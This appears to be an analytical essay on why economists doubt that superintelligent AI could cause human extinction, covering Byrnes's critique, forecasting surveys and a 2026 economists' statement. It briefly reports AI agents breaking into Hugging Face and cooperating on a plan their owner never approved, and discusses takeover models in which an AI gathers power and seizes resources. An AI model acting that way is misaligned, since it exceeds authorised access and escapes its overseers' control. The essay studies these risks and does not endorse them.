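Gans also addresses only one motive. The AI in his 2017 model takes everything without fearing anyone, because it is stronger and can use the resources. Its choice depends on whether it gains more by trading with people than by taking what they have, not on whether people find it valuable.

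Some people asked Gans whether he would be content to be ruled by a superintelligence. He replied, "have you seen those humans?" When they compared this future to *The Matrix*, he said that everyone was perfectly happy until Neo came along. He was joking, but in his answer he gave up human control and defended only survival. He said that the risk from superintelligence deserves to be taken seriously, but he was more concerned about the years before superintelligence arrives, when AI will be strong enough for malicious people to do serious harm with it.

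## How far economic habits of thought explain the doubts

Gans expects an equilibrium to restrain a superintelligence, Hanson relies on competition, and Cowen looks at what investors do with their money. Economists apply the same ideas to rents, strikes and the price of fish, so their training may explain why they doubt the extinction argument. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made that accusation in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025). He thinks economics textbooks teach ideas that are excellent for most purposes but misleading about AGI.

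Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, software and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company and running it for years. He agreed that no such system existed when he wrote. He objects to the words "labor" and "capital," the assumption that markets reach equilibrium, the use of GDP to measure change, and the emphasis on trade over force.

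### AI as a tool

Economists divide what goes into production into labor, which people supply, and capital, which people own. Because AGI isn't human, they class it as capital, like an injection-molding machine. Nobody asks what such a machine wants, or whether it will turn on its owner once it is stronger. Byrnes thinks that people who have seen films about robots or read about colonialism immediately ask those questions about AGI, and that economics courses teach them to stop.

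Acemoglu's productivity estimate is the clearest example of treating AI as a tool. It models AI as a cheaper way for a firm to do some of its tasks and leaves out the possibility that an AI could start a rival firm. In Gans's 2017 model, by contrast, AI is an agent that has a goal, gathers power and distrusts its successor. Hanson also thinks of AI systems as agents, and calls them our mind children. Both men still doubt that AI will kill everyone, so the habit of treating AI as a tool can't explain every economist's doubts.

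Treating AI as capital works well for software that does nothing until someone uses it. An economist studying how a translation program will affect translators' pay has no reason to ask about the program's motives. The approach works less well as owners leave more decisions to the system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's property, but they still cooperated on a plan OpenAI had never approved.

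One reader of the essay objected that an economy needs final consumers, and that AI systems don't want films or restaurant meals. Byrnes answered with an example from farming. Where slavery was legal, accountants presumably treated a slave's food as a cost of growing wheat, like fuel for a tractor. If the slave becomes a paid worker and buys the same food, it counts as consumption and GDP rises, though nobody eats more than before. The accounting depends on who owns whom, not on what the worker can do. Similarly, calling AGI capital implies that somebody owns it, but not that the owner can control it.

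Economists can correct this habit with their own tools. Jakub Growiec, who helped write the formula for p(doom), welcomed the essay and pointed to his earlier distinction between physical work, done by muscles or motors, and information processing, done by brains or computers. Under this distinction, AGI competes directly with human brains. Cowen is not a clear example of the habit. A critic of the essay quoted him as writing that AI is partly an increase in labor, partly an increase in capital and partly a gain in productivity, and that none of these describes it well.

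### Equilibrium

Byrnes's complaint about markets combines two facts that economists accept separately. First, there is no fixed amount of work to be done, so when a country's population grows, people find new things to do and wages need not fall. Second, products get cheaper as their makers gain experience. Only the first fact applies to human labor, because people can't be mass-produced. Refrigerators do get cheaper, but demand for them levels off once every kitchen has one. AGI would get cheaper as its makers gained experience, and it could also keep finding new work to do.

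Suppose an AI worker costs $50 an hour and produces goods worth $60 in that time, so firms buy more of them. If the cost falls by 20 percent each time the total number ever built doubles, it drops to $40 after one doubling and $32 after two. As long as there is more work worth $60 an hour, each drop gives firms a stronger reason to buy, and they never reach a price at which they stop.

A reader replied that a market can balance at every moment while prices and quantities keep changing, and that economists routinely study growing economies. The reader also expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow things down. Byrnes thought that AGIs would find designs that avoided a shortage, and noted that the brain achieves human-level thinking using sugar, water and oxygen. The reader is right about what equilibrium means. Because a chip factory takes years to build, the reader may well also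 be right about shortages in the first few years, and Byrnes about later years.

A simpler problem is that a market can be in equilibrium even if some participants can't survive at its prices. When trucks and tractors became cheap, the market for horses' work settled at a price that didn't cover most horses' feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. In the extinction argument, humans are in the horses' position.

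Hanson could answer that horses owned no shares, whereas he expects people to live on their investments. That difference is real, but it depends on somebody enforcing the owners' rights. As Byrnes complained, an introductory course proves that trade is better than isolation, but "killing people and taking their stuff" is sometimes better than either for the killer. The jungle economy that Gans borrowed shows that economists can model this, though they don't usually start with such models.

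Reasoning from equilibrium works well when many participants of roughly equal strength will deal with each other again and can respond to each other's moves, as in Hanson's world of competing firms. It fails if one side can eliminate the other, because the loser can no longer respond. Cowen's 2023 essay, unlike Hanson's, didn't rely on any equilibrium. Cowen expected AI to upset most existing arrangements and made no claim about where things would settle.

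### Gradual change

Cowen and Nordhaus both expect the economy to change slowly. Nordhaus dated the singularity by extending trends in a straight line. Another of Byrnes's readers said that economists typically look back only about a hundred years. Over that period American growth has been remarkably steady. Hanson looks back as far as the foragers and expects an economy that doubles every few months.

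So far the habit has produced good forecasts of GDP, which has hardly responded to AI. Byrnes says that GDP is the wrong measure, because a cheap new technology could transform the world while regulated industries stay expensive and hold GDP down. A critic replied that if AGI transformed most industries, real GDP would show it. I think the critic is right about a transformation that has already spread through the economy, but GDP would give little warning if the danger came before that.

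To show that very fast growth is physically possible, Byrnes mentions cyanobacteria, which build copies of themselves from common materials and sunlight and can double in a day. Bacteria eventually run out of light or phosphorus, and factories that copied themselves would run out of something too. The example still shows that steady growth of 2 percent a year isn't a law of nature. That rate depends on how fast people can learn, build and have children. If those stopped being the slow steps, economists could no longer rely on their habit of expecting steady growth.

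### Prices, actions and formal models

Cowen and Caplan trust what people do with their money more than what they say. Acemoglu doesn't, at least for firms, because a self-checkout kiosk can be profitable for a store and still leave the country poorer. Judging people by what they do with their money is useful when someone praises a company while selling its shares, but much less useful when people can't profit from being right.

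An exchange under the essay shows that a sincere belief about 2045 is very hard to test with money, even when both sides are willing. A reader wanted to bet on Byrnes's predictions. Byrnes declined because, if his beliefs about AGI are right, he expects both of them to be dead before the bet pays. The reader then offered to pay him in advance, but only if he predicted doom fairly soon, since otherwise the money would earn more if invested. Byrnes had put AGI 5 to 25 years away, and perhaps sooner or later than that.

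Cowen also asked for a formal model, which Caplan never seems to have needed. Asking for one is useful when it makes people state their assumptions, but it is a mistake to treat the lack of a model as evidence of safety. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among the mothers fell from about 18 percent in April to about 2 percent in June. He couldn't explain well why this worked, and many colleagues wrongly dismissed him. But he had death rates to show them, and people who fear extinction have nothing comparable. Cowen also applies this standard unevenly, since he calls his own forecast of AI's effect on growth very much a guess.

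### Whether training is the cause

Economics training can't be the whole explanation, because economists with the same training have reached the opposite conclusion. Jones, Growiec and Prettner used standard models to argue for spending heavily on AI safety and, in some cases, for not building the technology at all. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, accuses the discipline of neglecting extinction. He thinks economists' tools suit small changes and risks that somebody can price, but he uses them to explain why countries spend too little on survival.

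Many people who never studied economics are doubters too. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that found few of them worried about an existential threat. Surveys in which AI researchers give substantial odds of extinction seem to conflict with this, perhaps partly because the questions differ. A researcher can put the chance at 5 percent when asked for a number and still not list extinction among his worries. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in one of the surveys that asked for a number. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of its questions assumed the doomers' view.

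Byrnes's evidence is mostly conversations with economists and a handful of their posts. One reader pointed out that most of the posts Byrnes linked to were about narrow AI. Even if every economist he met had the blind spot, he couldn't tell whether economics causes it or attracts people who already have it. To find out, someone would have to question students before and after an economics course and compare them with students who took chemistry.

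The economists who replied to Byrnes disagreed with one another. One said that the profession was "brainwashed" into thinking that capital always gives workers more to do, and that his colleagues understood AGI less well than people picked at random. Another, saddened by the essay, thought that academics in every field doubt superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so, and that economists' distrust of grand claims makes them right more often than not. Byrnes answered that the ten-year timeline can't be what matters, since people worry about the climate in 2100, and that anyone who really expected superintelligence within fifty years would build their life around it. I'm not sure they would, since many people know they will be dead within fifty years and don't think about it most days.

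In the discussion, Byrnes retreated to a more modest position, agreeing that economists are no more to blame than anyone else. He compared them to a man with a hammer. They study automation, so they see AGI as more automation, while soldiers see a weapon and programmers see the chatbots of 2025. This seems much more plausible to me than the title of his essay. It means training influences the reasons people give for their doubts, though they might well have had the doubts anyway.

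### Economists and others answer the same questions

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues came close to testing the accusation in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which put the same questions to economists and other people. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

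Respondents estimated the chances of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle nearly all the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work and does years of research in months or even days. Respondents then forecast the economy overall and within each scenario.

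The economists didn't dismiss the technology. On average, they gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The public gave the rapid scenario 18 percent, and the superforecasters gave it 13 percent. But the economists doubted that even the rapid scenario would change the economy very much. The table shows each group's median forecasts.

| Group | Yearly growth in 2045–2049, all things considered | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labor force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
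|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% |

The economists expected gradual change even when they had to assume machines that outperform people at most kinds of work. They forecast a growth rate that the United States last sustained for a decade in the 1990s. They explained that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity, and they also cited trade wars, an aging population and the time it takes to build power plants.

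But the other groups expected much the same. Members of the public, most of whom presumably have little training in economics, forecast growth only one percentage point higher than economists did. Every group's median was far below the 30 percent a year that some writers on explosive growth discuss. The median economist's range for the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that the differences between groups are small compared with the differences within them. If training in economics makes it harder to imagine a transformed economy, something else has nearly the same effect on people without that training.

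The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. This gives Byrnes some support, because it means an economist can expect very capable AI and still expect ordinary results. One of his critics had thought that economists and people who fear AI differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become. Tom Cunningham, an economist who studies AI, had similarly said that growth forecasts differ mainly because forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become.

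Between 11 and 21 percent of the economists, depending on the question, gave inconsistent answers. They assigned the rapid scenario a real probability and a wide range of outcomes, but then gave an overall forecast too narrow to include it. Forgetting a possibility they had just accepted is a little like the blind spot Byrnes describes.

Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known people that included Nobel laureates, so the results are very little help in understanding people like Acemoglu and Nordhaus. The scenarios may also have encouraged modest answers, because they required only that AI match people's cost and reliability. They describe what AI can do but not the possibility that it might have aims of its own.

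Economists differed from the public most over policy. Only 14 percent of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public. Economists preferred retraining, which 72 percent of them supported. Economics seems to go with strong views about what governments should do, whatever its effect on people's imagination.

### Politics and knowledge of the technology

Distrust of government might explain some of the doubt. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published an experiment in which Republicans read about climate change and a proposed remedy. Scientists' forecast of warming was accepted by 55 percent of them when the remedy was a free-market one, but by only 22 percent when it was regulation. People are apparently less willing to believe in a problem if they dislike the solution. The usual solutions proposed for extinction risk are pauses,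 licenses and treaties. Cowen, Hanson and Caplan all teach at George Mason, whose economists are known for distrusting government, and Cowen's complaint on EconTalk about empowering the state fits that pattern.

Politics can't explain Acemoglu's doubts, though. He wants society to steer AI, yet he still described the extreme fear of it as misplaced. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote an essay with "Just Relax" in its subtitle. In the conclusion, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he uses Acemoglu as his example of the thinking he opposes. Acemoglu had warned that disrupting a complex society can have unforeseen consequences. The two men would regulate AI very differently, and neither has made extinction his main concern.

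Familiarity with AI doesn't neatly separate the two sides either. Cochrane said on a Cato Institute podcast in 2026 that he was still a light user of AI because he was waiting to see which model turned out best. Hanson thinks he can follow the big picture without the technical details. But Cowen has urged everyone to use AI more, and he doubts extinction as confidently as either of them. Acemoglu changed his mind as the models improved, but mainly about whether they could reason. Jones and Anton Korinek, another economist who takes AI very seriously, are both on leave at Anthropic, but Jones was writing about extinction before he went there. Knowing more about AI seems to have more effect on how soon economists expect it to matter than on whether they think it could kill everyone. AI researchers, who know the most about it, also disagree about whether it could.

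### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, some of the best-known economists jointly said that they took AI seriously. Korinek, Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of Toronto organized a short statement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on July 13 with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000.

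The statement begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." It says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as a benefit. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it toward complementing people.

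Cowen and Acemoglu both signed the statement. Cowen's signature is surprising because he expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth, but the statement says only that a transformation *could* happen. Acemoglu said on X that the pursuit of AGI was an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and that steering AI had to come first. That week, *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported Acemoglu's view that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. A month earlier he had repeated that AI would affect about 5 percent of tasks. The two figures measure different things, but it is hard to see how both could be right.

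Lichtenberg (2026) read the statement as an admission by economists that they are flying blind. Cunningham similarly compared the situation to driving in fog. But signing the statement required no opinion about extinction, because the text doesn't mention extinction or the possibility that people might lose control of AI. Axios attributed the wide support to the statement's tight, vague wording.

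Noah Smith declined to sign the appeal. On Noahpinion, he compared it to the politician's fallacy, the reasoning that something must be done and so any action will do. Cochrane wrote "You must be kidding" on X and asked how policymakers could steer AI before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

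Cochrane gave a fuller argument on the Cato Institute podcast. He said that when deciding whether regulation is needed, economists presume that markets work, and anyone who disagrees must identify a market failure, show that a rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He was a little embarrassed for the signers, he said, because nobody had said what the market failure was.

In a lecture two months earlier, Leigh had listed three textbook market failures that apply to extinction. Most of the people who would lose by extinction haven't been born, so they can't pay anyone to prevent it. Safety work in one country protects every other country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. And a company keeps much of the profit from a more powerful AI system, while the benefits of a safer one go mostly to its rivals and to later generations. Under his own procedure, Cochrane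 would have to take these failures seriously.

He has a better case on the rest of the procedure. He predicts that a regulator with the power to approve AI models would start by asking them who won the 2020 election, and that censorship would follow. He also suspects that the big AI companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Leigh's argument shows that markets will provide too little safety, but it doesn't show that governments would do better, and Leigh expects each government to leave the others to pay for it.

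Cochrane would wait for problems to occur and then deal with them. That is sensible advice about jobs, his main subject. He observed that airplanes were dangerous at first and nobody needed a regulator to tell Orville Wright where to put the flaps. But an early airplane could kill only the people in it and perhaps a few below. He also said that risks nobody has thought of worry him much more than cyberattacks, which fits oddly with a policy of waiting.

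### What the surveys didn't ask

Other reports suggest that economists are changing their minds, at least about work. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes an article reporting that most still see little evidence that AI is disrupting the job market, but have begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon could. They haven't moved far. In a Wall Street Journal survey cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight of sixteen leading economists expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses, and three expected gains.

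These surveys don't measure what economists think about extinction. In May 2023, the month of the one-sentence statement on extinction, a panel of economists answered a survey about AI that, according to VoxEU, had one question about growth and one about unemployment. The Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls leading economists, asked its panel about the same two subjects. Karger and colleagues asked about topics ranging from electricity use to life satisfaction, but not about the chance of human extinction.

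The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some of the economists surveyed, when explaining their GDP forecasts, listed existential risk among the extreme outcomes that might affect GDP. They had evidently thought about the risk without being asked about it.

The famous doubters may or may not be typical of economists. They are well known partly because they write columns and blogs, and a columnist with a strong opinion attracts more attention than a professor who puts the risk at 3 percent and doesn't write about it. It would be useful to ask a few hundred economists, as well as some historians and chemists, the same question that AI researchers have already answered.

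### Cowen on the decline of marginalism

Economists' habit of reasoning at the margin affects all the others. They have reasoned this way since the 1870s, when the method solved an old puzzle about why water, which we need to live, costs less than diamonds, which we don't. The price of water depends on what one more glass is worth to us, and we usually have plenty already. But that price doesn't measure what we would pay to avoid losing all the water there is.

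Economists run into the same difficulty when they put a value on survival. The usual figure of $10 million for a life comes from choices about small risks. A worker might accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000, but that doesn't mean he would accept certain death for $10 million. Jones lets the value of life rise as people get richer, but he still has to apply a figure drawn from small risks to the risk of extinction.

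Cowen has also come to doubt the method, for reasons that have more to do with economics than with extinction. The blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok is named after the marginal revolution of the 1870s, as is his March monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. In the monograph, he says that marginalism's intuitions are already failing and that he expects it to dwindle.

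This makes his 2023 essay harder to defend, because he appealed to that kind of trained intuition when he told readers to let their inner Hayekian pull them away from long arguments about extinction. If economists can no longer rely on it even in their own subject, they have less reason to rely on it when thinking about superintelligence. This helps the people who fear AI only a little, since they also depend on intuitions, in their case about minds that nobody has yet encountered.

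The blog New Savanna concluded that Cowen had given up and was waiting for AI to take over, but four months later he signed a statement asking economists to help steer it.
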